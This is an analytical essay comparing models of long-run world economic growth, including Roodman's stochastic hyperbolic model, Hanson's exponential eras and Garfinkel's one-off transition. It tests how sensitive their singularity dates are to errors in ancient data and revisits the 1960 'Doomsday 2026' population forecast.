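He rejects least squares because it treats each gap between predicted and actual growth as independent of the others. If growth depends on the economy's size, a shock also affects later growth. A plague that shrinks the economy in 1350 lowers its expected growth in 1360 and 1400. An equation that correctly describes growth over five years therefore cannot have the same form over ten, yet Kremer applied one equation to periods ranging from ten to 700,000 years.

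Roodman's alternative adds a random shock at every instant:

dY = (s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) dt + σ × √(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

- dY is the change in output over a very short time, dt.
- s × Y^(1+B) is the super-exponential growth from the basic equation.
- δ × Y is a constant percentage loss or gain, such as the loss of old knowledge.
- dW is a random shock, independent of all earlier ones, and σ sets the typical size of the shocks.

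The formula for the shocks looks odd because Roodman chose it for convenience. Switching from Y to Y^(−B), as in the derivation above, turns the equation into one that mathematicians had already solved and that economists use in finance. Given output at one date, the solution provides the probability of every possible level at the next. Roodman then looks for the parameter values that make the observed series most probable, a method called maximum likelihood.

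Roodman compared least squares with maximum likelihood by simulating many histories with a known B of 0.552. The least-squares estimates had a standard deviation of 0.136, compared with 0.05 for maximum likelihood. Roodman acknowledges that maximum likelihood had an advantage because his own model generated the histories.

His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. It uses 35 observations from 10,000 BCE to 2019, with only one per decade after 1950 because short-term fluctuations in annual data could bias B downward. He left out earlier observations because the development of language may have changed how growth worked. The median singularity date is 2047, with a standard error of eight years. Three other selections of observations gave values of B from 0.43 to 0.63 and median singularity dates from 2041 to 2073.

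The forecast of 2047 starts from the growth rate that the fitted equation gives for 2019 output ($73,640 billion), which is about 7% a year. At that rate the time left before the singularity is 1 ÷ (0.552 × 0.071), or about 25 years, which is close to Roodman's median. But output in his series grew by only 2.9% in 2019. Starting from 2.9%, the same B puts the singularity around 2080. The earlier date requires growth to return to the curve immediately, which assumes that recent slow growth has no bearing on future growth.

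The model can treat slow growth this way partly because it assumes very large shocks. On Roodman's estimates, a typical one-year shock in 2019 would be about 10 percentage points. Actual annual growth stayed between −0.7% and 7.3% from 1950 to 2019. Roodman warns that his formula might misjudge the randomness in economic history, because it ties the size of the shocks to B.

He also calculates that the probability of the economy never reaching infinity is about 1 in 10^69. That figure assumes the model is exactly right, so it doesn't show how confident anyone should be.

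### Hanson's exponential eras

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a paper he revised in 2000, describes history as a few eras of steady growth. According to Open Philanthropy, Hanson was the first to study output, and not just population, over such a long span. His simplest model adds up several exponential curves:

output = c₁ × 2^(t/D₁) + c₂ × 2^(t/D₂) + …

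Each term has its own starting size (c) and doubling time (D). A fast-growing term can start so small that it has no visible effect for thousands of years. Farming, for example, spread for several millennia before it dominated the world economy. Once the new term overtakes the old one, total output grows at nearly the new rate.

Hanson fitted two versions of the model to 54 data points going back to two million BC:

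| Era | Sum of four terms: doubling time | Growth, % a year | Dominant from | Three-era version: doubling time | Growth, % a year | Dominant from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 0.0003 | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 0.0003 | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 0.08 | 4700 BC | 909 years | 0.08 | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1.2 | 1730 | – | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 4.7 | 1903 | 6.3 years | 11.6 | 2020 |

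The unnamed era is hard to interpret and may only be there to make the transition to industry slow enough. Hanson therefore preferred the version with three eras, which lets each transition have its own speed. It combines an old era x and a new era z as (x^a + z^a)^(1/a), which is ordinary addition when a is 1. The transition is more sudden when a is larger and very gradual when a is close to zero. Hanson estimated a as 2.4 for the transition to farming and 0.094 for the transition to industry.

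The three-era version has predicted growth poorly since Hanson published it. When the new era overtakes the old one, both have equal weight in total growth, which implies annual growth of 5% to 6% around 2020. Roodman's series shows about half that. Hanson used a version of De Long's estimates that adds a fourfold gain for new and better goods between 1800 and 2000, but if that gain is spread evenly over the two centuries, it explains only about 0.7 percentage points of the gap in annual growth.

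Hanson put the four-term version to a more demanding test by fitting it only to data up to 1900. It predicted a 35-fold rise in output over the twentieth century, while the three-era version predicted a 22-fold rise. The actual rise in his series was 37-fold. This is good evidence that a sum of exponentials can capture the speed of industrial growth, although Hanson designed the model knowing what had happened after 1900.

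### A single transition, or none

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel argues for a simpler explanation of the clear increase in growth in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. It could have been a one-off transition rather than the continuation of an old trend. Earlier growth need not have followed a neat curve, and could have varied between places and centuries while staying below some maximum rate.

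Garfinkel's reasons come mostly from how different the two kinds of economy were. Before the transition, most people farmed, nearly all energy came from plants and animals, news travelled no faster than a horse or a ship, and organised research hardly existed. One explanation of the change, from the economic historian Robert Allen, is that high English wages, raised by trade, and cheap coal made it profitable to replace workers with machines. Once factories and research were established, growth sustained itself. Garfinkel also points out that growth differs enormously between modern countries in ways that population does not explain, and that removing an obstacle such as bad government can make growth surge.

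Garfinkel fitted the basic equation to population data up to 1700 and got a range for B of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. This range excludes Kremer's value of about 1, but it includes both zero, which means steady growth, and 0.43, the lowest of Roodman's estimates. The result is therefore weak evidence against acceleration in general.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that the comparison should cover longer periods. World output grew about fivefold between the year 1 and 1700. At that rate, it would have grown 13,000-fold over the previous 10,000 years. Roodman's series has it growing only 49-fold, so growth must have been much slower before the year 1 than after it. But Christiano accepted that this evidence depends on the shaky estimate for the year 1. If output only doubled between then and 1500, the same rate would give a 100-fold rise over the earlier period,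 much closer to the 49-fold rise in the series.

Nielsen (2016), in *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth*, claims by contrast that there was never a takeoff. He plots 1 divided by output, which falls in a straight line if B is exactly 1. Maddison's world figures lie close to such a line from 1000 to 1955, and Nielsen concludes that the Industrial Revolution had no effect on the path of growth. His curve reaches infinity in 1972, but he argues that growth stopped following it around 1955.

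The table tests this claim against Roodman's updated version of Maddison's series. The last column assumes steady growth of 0.17% a year from 1000 onwards, the average rate up to 1700.

| Year | Roodman's series, billion 1990 dollars | Nielsen's curve | Steady growth of 0.17% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 1500 | 274 | 248 | 282 |
| 1600 | 350 | 315 | 335 |
| 1700 | 397 | 430 | 397 |
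| 1820 | 741 | 770 | 487 |
| 1870 | 1,128 | 1,147 | 531 |
| 1913 | 2,767 | 1,981 | 571 |
| 1950 | 5,318 | 5,292 | 609 |

Nielsen's curve fits well in most years. Steady growth fits at least as well up to 1700, but doesn't fit at all after that. The same figures are therefore compatible with seven centuries of steady growth followed by a takeoff, a pattern Nielsen says the data contradict.

Nielsen's method of plotting 1 divided by output also hides errors in recent years. His curve is 28% too low in 1913, but on a chart that starts in 1000, the gap is less than 2% of the chart's height. He reports that Maddison's figure for the year 1 is 77% away from the curve. For Africa he needs two curves, with growth by his measure becoming about four times faster in 1820. But he is right that a smooth hyperbola looks flat and then suddenly steep on an ordinary chart, so a sharp bend in such a chart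 is not evidence of a break.

### What counts as a better fit

Hanson reports an average error of 1.8% for his sum of four exponentials, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola. Christiano objects that models with several eras have more parameters, so they should fit better even if they are wrong. Hanson's has eight, while a hyperbola needs only two or three. An improvement this large would easily justify the extra parameters if the 54 data points were independent, but they are not, because the remaining errors rise and fall together over periods of 500 to 1,500 years.

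The comparison is also unfair to models of accelerating growth with random shocks, because Hanson fitted a hyperbola with fixed dates. If a plague delays growth by a century, every later observation will be off that curve, so one shock will be counted as an error many times. Roodman's model avoids this by predicting each observation from the one before. Hanson's result is therefore evidence against a hyperbola without shocks, but it does not show whether a model of separate growth eras fits better than Roodman's.

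Any curve fits any series if the modeller can attribute all the gaps between them to chance. To make a model testable, its author has to state how large the gaps should be and whether one gap should help predict the next. Kremer and Roodman do this, but Garfinkel does not specify a definite shape or error process for the one-off transition. When Christiano argued that three exponentials fit the data after 1500 terribly, Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting several centuries need not look like a sum of exponentials. That is reasonable as history, but it means almost no growth series could count against the hypothesis.

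If a model with independent shocks is right, its residuals, the gaps between the data and the fitted values, should be unrelated to one another. Kremer reports the Durbin–Watson statistic, which is about 2 when successive residuals are unrelated and falls towards 0 when they tend to have the same sign and size. It is only 0.89 in his regression through 1960 that weights longer periods more heavily. He suggests the relationship may have changed around 200 BC. He also found signs of a break in 1800, but only when he left out the data after 1960.

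Roodman checked where each observation fell in the range his model predicted from the previous one. If the model were right, high and low results should come in random order, but they do not. A pattern this strong would arise by chance 0.7% of the time. Output was increasingly high relative to the predictions in 1820, 1870 and 1913, then increasingly low from 1960 onwards. The model is missing something persistent, which could be a change in the economy around the Industrial Revolution, as Garfinkel suggests, or shocks that last for several decades.

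Roodman's model also fits far better than one with constant exponential growth, but neither Hanson nor Garfinkel believes that a single growth rate describes the last 12,000 years. A fairer test would give the models with separate growth eras or a one-off transition explicit error processes, like Roodman's, and compare all the models on the same data. Garfinkel and Christiano discuss what such a comparison might find, but neither presents one.

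Some of the disagreement comes from considering different values of B. Garfinkel tests the claim that the growth rate rises in proportion to size, which means a B of 1. Rejecting that claim does not rule out Roodman's estimate of 0.55, which also leads to a singularity. For world population, Roodman's method gives a B of 0.56, about half of Kremer's estimate. Part of the difference may come from the extra decades of falling fertility in Roodman's data.

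For predictions about this century, the size of B matters much more than whether it is positive. A B of 0.1 would be hard to distinguish from steady growth in data this poor, and at 3% growth it would put the singularity more than three centuries away.

### Another era

Even if we reject the smooth curve, growth could still speed up, since growth that has jumped before could jump again. Cold Takes describes Hanson's paper as the main attempt to work out what another jump would look like.

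Hanson assumes that the next transition will resemble earlier ones. In the three-era version of his model, growth became roughly 240 times faster with farming and 150 times faster with industry. Dividing the industrial era's doubling time of 6.3 years by similar factors gives a world economy that doubles every one to two and a half weeks. To estimate the date, he assumes that each era lasts for a similar number of doublings. Depending on how he counts them, this puts the start of the next era in 1976, in 1996, or between 2067 and 2120.

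These forecasts depend on how Hanson divides up history and on only two or three earlier transitions, one of which comes from the growth of animal brains before humans existed. In the four-term version, growth sped up about 15-fold when the unnamed era began and about fourfold when the industrial era began. If the next jump is like one of those, the economy will double every one to four years.

Hanson thinks it unreasonable to expect an endless series of ever-faster eras, because output would then become infinite in a finite time. Roodman points out that the model implies exactly this if nothing stops the jumps. If each era has a similar number of doublings but is 100 times faster than the last, the eras shrink in the same way as the doubling times of a hyperbolic curve, so the economy can reach a singularity even though it grows exponentially within each era.

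Garfinkel hypothesizes a one-off transition, which provides no pattern to extend, and concludes that there is less reason to expect an explosion in growth than the smooth curve suggests. Christiano thinks uncertainty about what caused past accelerations should make people more open to another one. He sees a real chance of a significant acceleration each time the economy doubles, though he considers stagnation more likely than usual after several decades of slowing growth.

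## Testing whether the fit survives errors in the data

Roodman's estimate of 0.55 for B has a standard error of 0.05. That margin mainly reflects the random shocks to growth that the model allows for, and it includes little of the uncertainty from errors in the data, such as a badly wrong guess of the world's population in 1 CE. Altering the data and fitting the curve again shows how much such errors matter.

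### Reruns with altered data

Roodman tested the fit against data errors in several ways. Two of the runs use HYDE's percentage ranges for population, written here as a fraction h, which is 1 for 10,000 BCE, 0.75 for 1 CE, 0.25 for 1700 and 0.01 for 2000. The first multiplies every output figure by e^(−h), which lowers output to 37% of its original value for 10,000 BCE, 47% for 1 CE and 99% for 2000. The second multiplies by e^h, which raises the figures for the same years by factors of 2.7, 2.1 and 1.01.

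Another run switches to De Long's series, in which income depends on population growth. The remaining runs change the start date or use annual data after 1950 instead of one figure per decade.

| Data | B | Median singularity date |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred run: from 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 |
| All figures scaled down | 0.49 | 2050 |
| All figures scaled up | 0.62 | 2043 |
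| Preferred series, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| De Long's series, ending in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |
| Annual data after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| Start in 1 million BCE | 0.63 | 2041 |
| Start in 1 million BCE, annual data after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |

B stays well above zero in every run. Roodman concludes that the results are not sensitive to the two scalings and that De Long's data affect them more but do not change the overall picture.

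B compares the rise in the growth rate with the rise in the economy's size. Scaling down the ancient figures lowers B because it makes the economy's total expansion look much larger but changes the growth rates only slightly.

De Long's data give a lower B but an earlier singularity. A lower B by itself would postpone the singularity, so the fitted growth rate in 2000, g, must be higher. The formula for the time left, 1 ÷ (B × g), implies that g is roughly 9% a year with De Long's data and 5% with the preferred series. The predicted date of 2022 has already passed.

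Recent data affect the date much more than scaling the ancient data does. Adding observations for 2010 and 2019 to the series that ends in 2000 moves the date from 2031 to 2047. Scaling the whole series up or down moves the date by only three or four years. Using annual data after 1950 postpones it by 26 years, even though these are the best-measured figures in the series.

The goodness-of-fit tests somewhat support Roodman's preference for ten-yearly data. If the model is right, observations should be spread evenly across the ranges it predicts for them. Both runs with annual data fail this test. The runs with ten-yearly data pass, but perhaps only because they have about a third as many observations, which makes a bad fit harder to detect.

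The start date hardly affects the model's forecast, but it greatly changes the estimated chance that growth would ever take off. In the run with annual data that starts in 1 million BCE, an economy of the size estimated for that date has a 98% chance of never taking off. Roodman simulated 99 histories from that starting point, and one reached sustained growth. In the preferred run, takeoff is practically certain from 10,000 BCE, and the median simulated history reaches infinity in 1527.

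AI Impacts found that the singularity date varied more with a simpler extrapolation. Projecting from around 0 to 500 CE gives a date between 1700 and 2000, projecting from 500 to 1000 CE gives around 2100, and projecting from 1300 to 1950 gives the late twentieth century. A forecast made from a short stretch of ancient history depends on only a few figures, so an error in one of them can shift the date by centuries.

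### How the fit allows for bad data

Roodman also gives uncertain observations less weight in all the runs. The weight is 1 ÷ (1 + 2h²), which is 0.33 for 10,000 BCE, 0.47 for 1 CE, 0.89 for 1700 and almost exactly 1 for 2000.

The formula comes from a rough argument. If the figures at the start and end of a period have independent errors of size h, the measured change has extra variance of about 2h² times output squared. Real shocks also get larger as output grows, so Roodman treats their variance as proportional to output squared. The squared gap between predicted and actual growth is therefore divided by 1 + 2h².

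These weights reduce the influence of weak data. However, they treat each step in the series separately, even though an error at one date affects growth both before and after it. HYDE's ranges also cover only population, while errors in output estimates also come from income.

A more basic limitation is that the two scaled runs always move neighbouring dates in the same direction and by similar proportions. If the figure for 1 CE is too low and the figure for 1500 is about right, correcting the error changes growth between them far more than either run does.

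### One wrong figure for 1 CE

Four world population figures from Kremer, reproduced in De Long's *Estimates of World GDP*, are enough to show the problem: 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in 1 CE, 425 million in 1500 and 2,500 million in 1950.

| Period | Growth, % a year | Geometric-mean population, millions |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE–1 CE | 0.037 | 26 |
| 1–1500 | 0.061 | 269 |
| 1500–1950 | 0.39 | 1,031 |

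Two periods give a rough estimate of B:

B = log(ratio of growth rates) ÷ log(ratio of geometric-mean populations)

Between the first two periods, growth becomes 1.63 times as fast and population 10.3 times as large, so B is log 1.63 ÷ log 10.3, or 0.21. Between the first and last periods, growth becomes 10.5 times as fast and population 39.5 times as large, so B is 0.64.

The table shows what happens if only the figure for 1 CE is wrong. It covers a true population lower or higher by a factor of 1.5, and the population at which the early acceleration disappears.

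| Population in 1 CE, millions | Growth before 1 CE, % a year | Growth 1–1500, % a year | B from first two periods | B from first and last periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 0.033 | 0.088 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| 170 | 0.037 | 0.061 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| 231 | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| 255 | 0.042 | 0.034 | −0.09 | 0.65 |

Steady growth from 4 million people in 10,000 BCE to 425 million in 1500 CE would have produced 231 million by 1 CE, almost exactly HYDE's estimate of 232 million.

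The early estimate of B is so fragile because an error in the population figure for 1 CE shifts the two growth rates in opposite directions. The ratio of the two average populations does not change, since that figure appears in both averages and cancels out. As a rule of thumb, raising the figure by 10% lowers B by about 0.06.

Errors at the other dates matter less for the early estimate. If the figure for 10,000 BCE is wrong by a factor of 1.5, B for the first two periods ranges only from 0.15 to 0.28, because the error is spread over 10,000 years. A similar error in the figure for 1500 gives a range of −0.05 to 0.34. B for the first and last periods stays between 0.54 and 0.74 in all these cases.

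The result also holds with other published population series, not just with invented errors. If we again assume a population of 4 million in 10,000 BCE, B for the first two periods is −0.02 with Biraben's figures and −0.10 with the United Nations' figures.

Earlier dates have the same problem. De Long says long-run population estimates are quite close together, except for Kenneth Blaxter's figure for around 5000 BC, which is about eight times higher than anyone else's. Roodman's series has 5 million people at that date, which implies that growth rose from 0.004% a year over the previous five millennia to 0.07% over the next five. With 40 million people, growth would instead fall from 0.046% to 0.029%. Blaxter's outlier may well be wrong, but the usual figure has little evidence behind it either.

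These examples also show why the scaled runs are falsely reassuring. Applying the upward scaling to all four populations raises B for the first and last periods from 0.64 to 0.76, but lowers B for the first two periods from 0.21 to −0.05. The overall fit looks more super-exponential even though the acceleration before 1500 has vanished. Scaling down lowers the first value to 0.56 and raises the second to 0.30.

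A perfectly smooth curve would need a much lower population for 1 CE. The super-exponential curve through the other three populations has a B of 0.62 and gives about 64 million people in 1 CE. That is just inside HYDE's range of 58 to 406 million, but every total in the Census Bureau's table is at least 170 million. Models with random shocks can account for the gap by treating the ancient population as above trend and the centuries that followed as a setback, but with data this poor, it is hard to tell a setback from a bad estimate.

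### What the data before 1700 can support

Garfinkel's regression uses population data only up to 1700, so it tests whether growth was already speeding up before the Industrial Revolution. It gave a B between about −0.2 and 0.5. When Roodman asked what would count as a test, Garfinkel proposed that, if the data were accurate, B fitted to the years from 5000 BC to 1700 should not be significantly below 0.5. The regression is borderline by that standard. Garfinkel gives the result almost no weight in either direction, because the data are so bad and because the regression assumes normally distributed errors instead of using Roodman's more careful treatment of shocks.

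Garfinkel's range describes how widely growth rates scatter around the curve if the population figures are correct. The very similar range in the worked example, −0.09 to 0.42, shows the effect of an error in one of those figures. If the two kinds of uncertainty are independent and of comparable size, together they give a range of roughly −0.3 to 0.6, which includes both steady growth and Roodman's estimate of 0.56 for population.

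Bad data may also have pushed Garfinkel's estimate down. If the population figure for one date is too high, the next period appears to start with a larger population and grow more slowly than it did. Independent errors therefore create a false link between large populations and slow growth, which lowers the fitted B. Shared errors and errors that drift over time need not have this effect, so correcting for it requires knowing which kind of error dominates.

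Roodman also tested the fit to output by predicting each observation from the earlier ones alone. For the earliest dates, the fitting procedure often failed to find an answer, and it became stable only around 1500. For most of the period the data cover, then, the earlier observations alone could not have supported a confident forecast. According to a comment on Garfinkel's essay, when Roodman fitted the model to data through 1700, output in 1820 was higher than the model predicted, with a p-value of about 0.1. This is weak evidence that something changed after 1700.

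### What is left without the figure for 1 CE

Paul Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, accepted that the figure for 1 CE could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, enough to "totally kill any inference about growth rates". But he argued that discarding the figure removes only one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration, and should make people more uncertain but not lead them to favour sudden jumps.

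Christiano divides history into three periods of roughly equal importance: before 10,000 BCE, from 10,000 BCE to 1500 CE, and after 1500. Garfinkel's criticism mainly concerns the middle period. Growth still appears to have been slower before farming and much faster after 1500. Christiano also pointed out that discarding the data for 1 to 1500 CE removes some of the main evidence against continuous acceleration.

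Garfinkel answered that the data after 1500 also fit a drawn-out transition. Potatoes and maize from the Americas may have caused much of the early modern rise in population, which could make it a one-off event. The exact shape of the curve is uncertain too. Garfinkel recalled that even in the 1970s, some estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%.

They also disagreed about how to weigh time. Another commenter suggested that Christiano expects growth to speed up once every so many doublings of the economy, while Garfinkel's regressions give every year equal weight. In Roodman's series, 96% of the years between 10,000 BCE and 2019 come before 1500, but 52% of the doublings in output come after it. A millennium of stagnation in ancient times is therefore weak evidence against acceleration if time is measured in doublings, because hardly any would have happened in it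 anyway.

Garfinkel has the better case on what the data show, since the evidence for acceleration between 10,000 BCE and 1500 depends on figures that nobody can defend to within a factor of 1.5. Christiano is right that the weakness of those figures is not evidence for a one-off transition. Without reliable data for that period, the choice between the two views depends mostly on how much weight one gives to a simple model and how much to historians' accounts of what changed. Garfinkel himself called the two views "at least comparably plausible" in the absence of good long-run data.

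### Accelerations that ancient errors cannot remove

Some accelerations in growth are certain even without reliable ancient figures. In *Speeding-up and Missed Opportunities* (2015), Paul Romer, an economist known for explaining growth through the accumulation of ideas, recalls the evidence that convinced him growth at the technological frontier had been speeding up.

His calculation starts with an income of $40,000 per head in 2000 and real growth of 2% a year. *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*, from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gives about the same rate for frontier economies since 1900. Over 1,000 years, 2% growth multiplies income by about 400 million, so income in the year 1000 would have been $0.0001 per head, which nobody could have lived on. If growth had been slowing over the millennium, the starting income would have been even lower.

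The argument works because people need a minimum income to survive. Maddison's subsistence floor is worth roughly $500 at 2000 prices, so income can have risen at most about 80-fold since the year 1000. This limits average growth to 0.44% a year. If the true floor is half that amount, the limit rises only to 0.51%. If income had grown by 2% a year up to 2000, it would have been at Maddison's floor in about 1780.

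Romer adds that this reasoning no doubt influenced how Maddison worked backwards to his estimates. Maddison's low early incomes therefore don't independently support the calculation, though it doesn't need their support.

The calculation is strong evidence that growth sped up, but it does not show how. Income could have been flat until the eighteenth century and then grown by 2% a year, or growth could have accelerated for a thousand years.

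Population must also have grown much more slowly for most of history than it did from 1500 to 1950, when growth averaged 0.39% a year. Counting back at that rate from 425 million people in 1500 would leave only two people alive in about 3400 BCE.

The same method supports Christiano's claim that growth was slower before farming than after it. If the population had grown at 0.037% a year before 10,000 BCE, as it did over the next ten millennia, two people in about 49,000 BCE would have become 4 million by 10,000 BCE. But our species is around 300,000 years old. If the population in 10,000 BCE was ten times larger, growth over the next ten millennia falls to 0.014% a year, and the date with two people moves back only to about 126,000 BCE. In either case, average growth before 10,000 BCE must have been slower than growth over the ten millennia that followed.

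Average growth thus rose at least twice, once around the start of farming and again in the last few centuries. Both a smooth curve and Hanson's separate eras predict this. The evidence on whether growth also rose in between comes from the figures that are easiest to get wrong.

### How to run a fuller test

A better test would simulate many kinds of error and refit both types of model each time. Roodman's simulated histories, which he used to compare two methods of estimating B, include no measurement error in output.

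The simulation should include several kinds of error, because they affect growth rates differently:

| Kind of error | How to simulate it |
|---|---|
| Independent | Multiply each figure by its own random factor |
| Shared | Multiply all figures from the same source by one random factor |
| Drifting | Use a factor that grows steadily with distance from the present |
| Wrong rule for income | Change the subsistence floor, or switch between De Long's rule and Roodman's interpolation |
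| Copied or interpolated figures | Remove them and refit without them |

The last row could change the results a great deal. Of the 35 observed changes in Roodman's preferred run, 21 end in 1500 or earlier. Two of those changes are zero because the series puts output at exactly 88 billion dollars in 200, 400 and 500 CE. The source gives world population as 190 million at each of those dates, though it probably did not stay constant for three centuries.

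The procedure would have six steps:

1. Trace every figure to its source, and decide which figures would be wrong together.
2. Draw a random set of errors and apply them to the population figures.
3. Recalculate all the incomes that depend on population. Otherwise the simulation breaks the link between the two and treats one error as two.
4. Fit a smooth super-exponential model and a step-change model to the altered series. Both need explicit random shocks, and the step-change model should include a version with one transition and a version with several.
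5. Record B, the singularity date and the likelihood of the data under each model. The comparison should penalise extra parameters or test each model on dates left out of the fit.
6. Repeat this several thousand times for each kind of error.

The results should include the full spread of B and of the singularity dates, and how often each model wins. A median date alone would hide the cases in which B is near zero and the singularity is centuries away or never comes. If the smooth model wins with independent errors but loses with shared ones, readers need to know that the ranking depends on an assumption about how the estimates were made.

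The four-population example shows roughly what independent errors would do. Suppose HYDE's ranges describe errors in the logarithm of population, as in Roodman's scaled runs, but each date has its own error. A linear approximation then gives a B of 0.21 ± 0.48 from the first two periods and 0.64 ± 0.18 from the first and last. Even with errors this large, the acceleration across the whole span is clear, but the estimate for the years before 1500 is almost useless.

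Published figures already contain errors, so adding simulated ones makes the data noisier than they really are. The spread of results therefore measures how sensitive B is to errors and is not a probability distribution for the true B. One solution is to add errors of several sizes, see how the average B changes, and extrapolate back to zero error. Another is to treat true output as unknown and estimate it together with the growth model. Both still require a judgement about which errors are correlated.

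Researchers should also test the whole procedure on simulated histories whose true growth pattern they know. They could simulate a history with a single transition, add realistic errors, and count how often the smooth model still fits better. They would then repeat the test with a history of smoothly accelerating growth, counting how often the single-transition model fits better. If the wrong model fits better nearly half the time in both cases, researchers cannot use the real data to distinguish the two, however well either curve appears to fit.

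Christiano proposed adding measurement noise to both Roodman's model and a series of exponentials, then comparing how well each fit China's population, which he considered the only series in Garfinkel's essay that could provide evidence on its own. He expected Roodman's model to fit better despite having fewer parameters, but he did not report running the comparison.

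## Checking the trend against income per head and growth since 1800

The figures for the last two centuries are much better than those for antiquity, so they can be used to test the fitted curve without relying on guesses about the year 1. The end date of one famous extrapolation has also now passed.

### The population forecast for November 2026

In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two of his students at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published an article in *Science* titled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". Fruit flies in a jar stop multiplying as crowding and competition increase, but von Foerster, Mora and Amiot argued that because people can communicate and cooperate, a larger population may be better at overcoming shortages and dangers, and may grow faster as a result.

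They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted this formula:

N = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is world population and t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87, the divisor approaches zero and N approaches infinity. The growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left until 2026.87, so it reaches 1% with 99 years to go and 2% with about 50. The scale exponent B is 1 ÷ 0.99, or 1.01, almost exactly the value in the simplest version of Kremer's theory.

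The exact day comes from the decimal, since 13 November is 87% of the way through the year, but the paper gives a margin of error of five and a half years. Roodman suspects the authors chose the date somewhat informally and then fitted the other two numbers around it. The formula fits recent centuries better than ancient ones. It gives 95 million people for the year 1, far below 170 million, the lowest total in the Census Bureau's table.

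The table compares the formula with the population figures in Roodman's series.

| Year | Formula, billions | Actual, billions | Growth in formula, % a year | Actual growth, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.9 | 5.9 | 1.2 |
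| 2019 | 23 | 7.6 | 13 | 1.1 |

The formula gives a population of 205 billion for 1 January 2026. The actual population was around 8.3 billion, according to Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026) reports that researchers marked the predicted day with a conference in Vienna.

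Writers disagree about when population left the curve. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) puts the departure around 1993, while Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, says population was still ahead of schedule in 1994. *End of the world in 2026?* puts the departure around 2000.

These dates all refer to the size of the population. The growth rate fell below the formula's much earlier, in about 1974. Population had grown faster than the formula in the 1960s, and it took nearly twenty years of slower growth to erase that lead. In 1987, more than a decade after the growth rate fell below the formula's, Umpleby published a paper called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". For the same reason, a level of output close to a fitted curve is weak evidence that growth still follows the curve.

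### How seriously the authors meant it

The forecast was conditional. A line under the article's title says that population would approach infinity on that date if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. The authors wanted people to prevent this by roughly halving the birth rate.

Their presentation made it hard to tell what they intended. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, the historian MacEachern describes an early version, found in von Foerster's papers, in which humanity would "choke" to death. In the published version people are squeezed to death, which is funnier. Von Foerster had trained as a magician and was always deadpan in print. He once mistook a joking letter for a hostile one and wrote a withering reply, which he had to revise at the last minute.

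Others took the article at face value. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* described its equations as earnest and scholarly, and textbooks cited the formula into the 1980s. According to SciTechDaily, the authors defended both the mathematics and the conclusions when mathematicians and demographers called the work ridiculous. Their formal reply in 1962 was titled "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". Judging by that distinction, which seems the best guide to their intent, they meant the curve as a serious projection of a trend and the exact doomsday as a joke.

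The birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, so the condition in the forecast failed in roughly the way the authors recommended. Their account of the past may therefore still be right, but the outcome shows that a good fit to past data gives little warning that a trend is about to end. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right".

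Roodman's model, fitted to population data that include the fall in births, has a median singularity date of 2175, with a standard error of 48 years.

### Fitting the curve to income per head

If rising productivity drives the long-run acceleration, that acceleration should appear most directly in income per head in the richest countries. Roodman fitted his random-growth model to income per head for the world and for France, which he chose because its data go back a long way and it was near the economic frontier in both Roman and modern times.

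| Series | B | Median singularity date, simulated from 10,000 BCE | Median singularity date, simulated from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output | 0.55 | 1527 | 2047 |
| World population | 0.56 | 1831 | 2175 |
| World income per head | 1.70 | 6822 BCE | 2028 |
| French income per head | 0.95 | 6674 BCE | 2065 |

In both fits to income per head, the median simulated history reaches infinity before 6600 BCE, more than eight thousand years before the Industrial Revolution.

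In the series, world income per head rises from 400 dollars in 10,000 BCE to only 712 in 1820, then to 9,663 in 2019. Growth became far faster even though income had barely risen beforehand, so B has to be very high. No single value of B fits the whole series, either. The two-period method from earlier sections gives 7.5 between the ancient period and 1500–1820, and 2.1 between 1500–1820 and 1950–2019. For total output, the same periods give 0.56 and 0.67.

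The fitted equation is a compromise that misses in every era:

| Date | Growth of income per head in fitted equation, % a year | Actual growth, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 0.017 | 0.0015 (average to 1 CE) |
| 1820 | 0.07 | 0.43 (average to 1870) |
| 2019 | nearly 8 | 1.8 |

Growth of 0.017% a year is slow, but it is about eleven times the actual rate. On a curve this steep, it leads to takeoff within a few thousand years.

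The ancient part of this failure deserves little weight, because the nearly flat incomes come largely from Maddison's subsistence floor. The misses after 1820 are more serious. The French fit adds less than it seems to, because it has only 21 observations, the first two of which Roodman copied from the world series, and the standard error of its 2065 date is 43 years. French income was also almost the same in 1820 as in 1400.

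### Why extrapolators use total output

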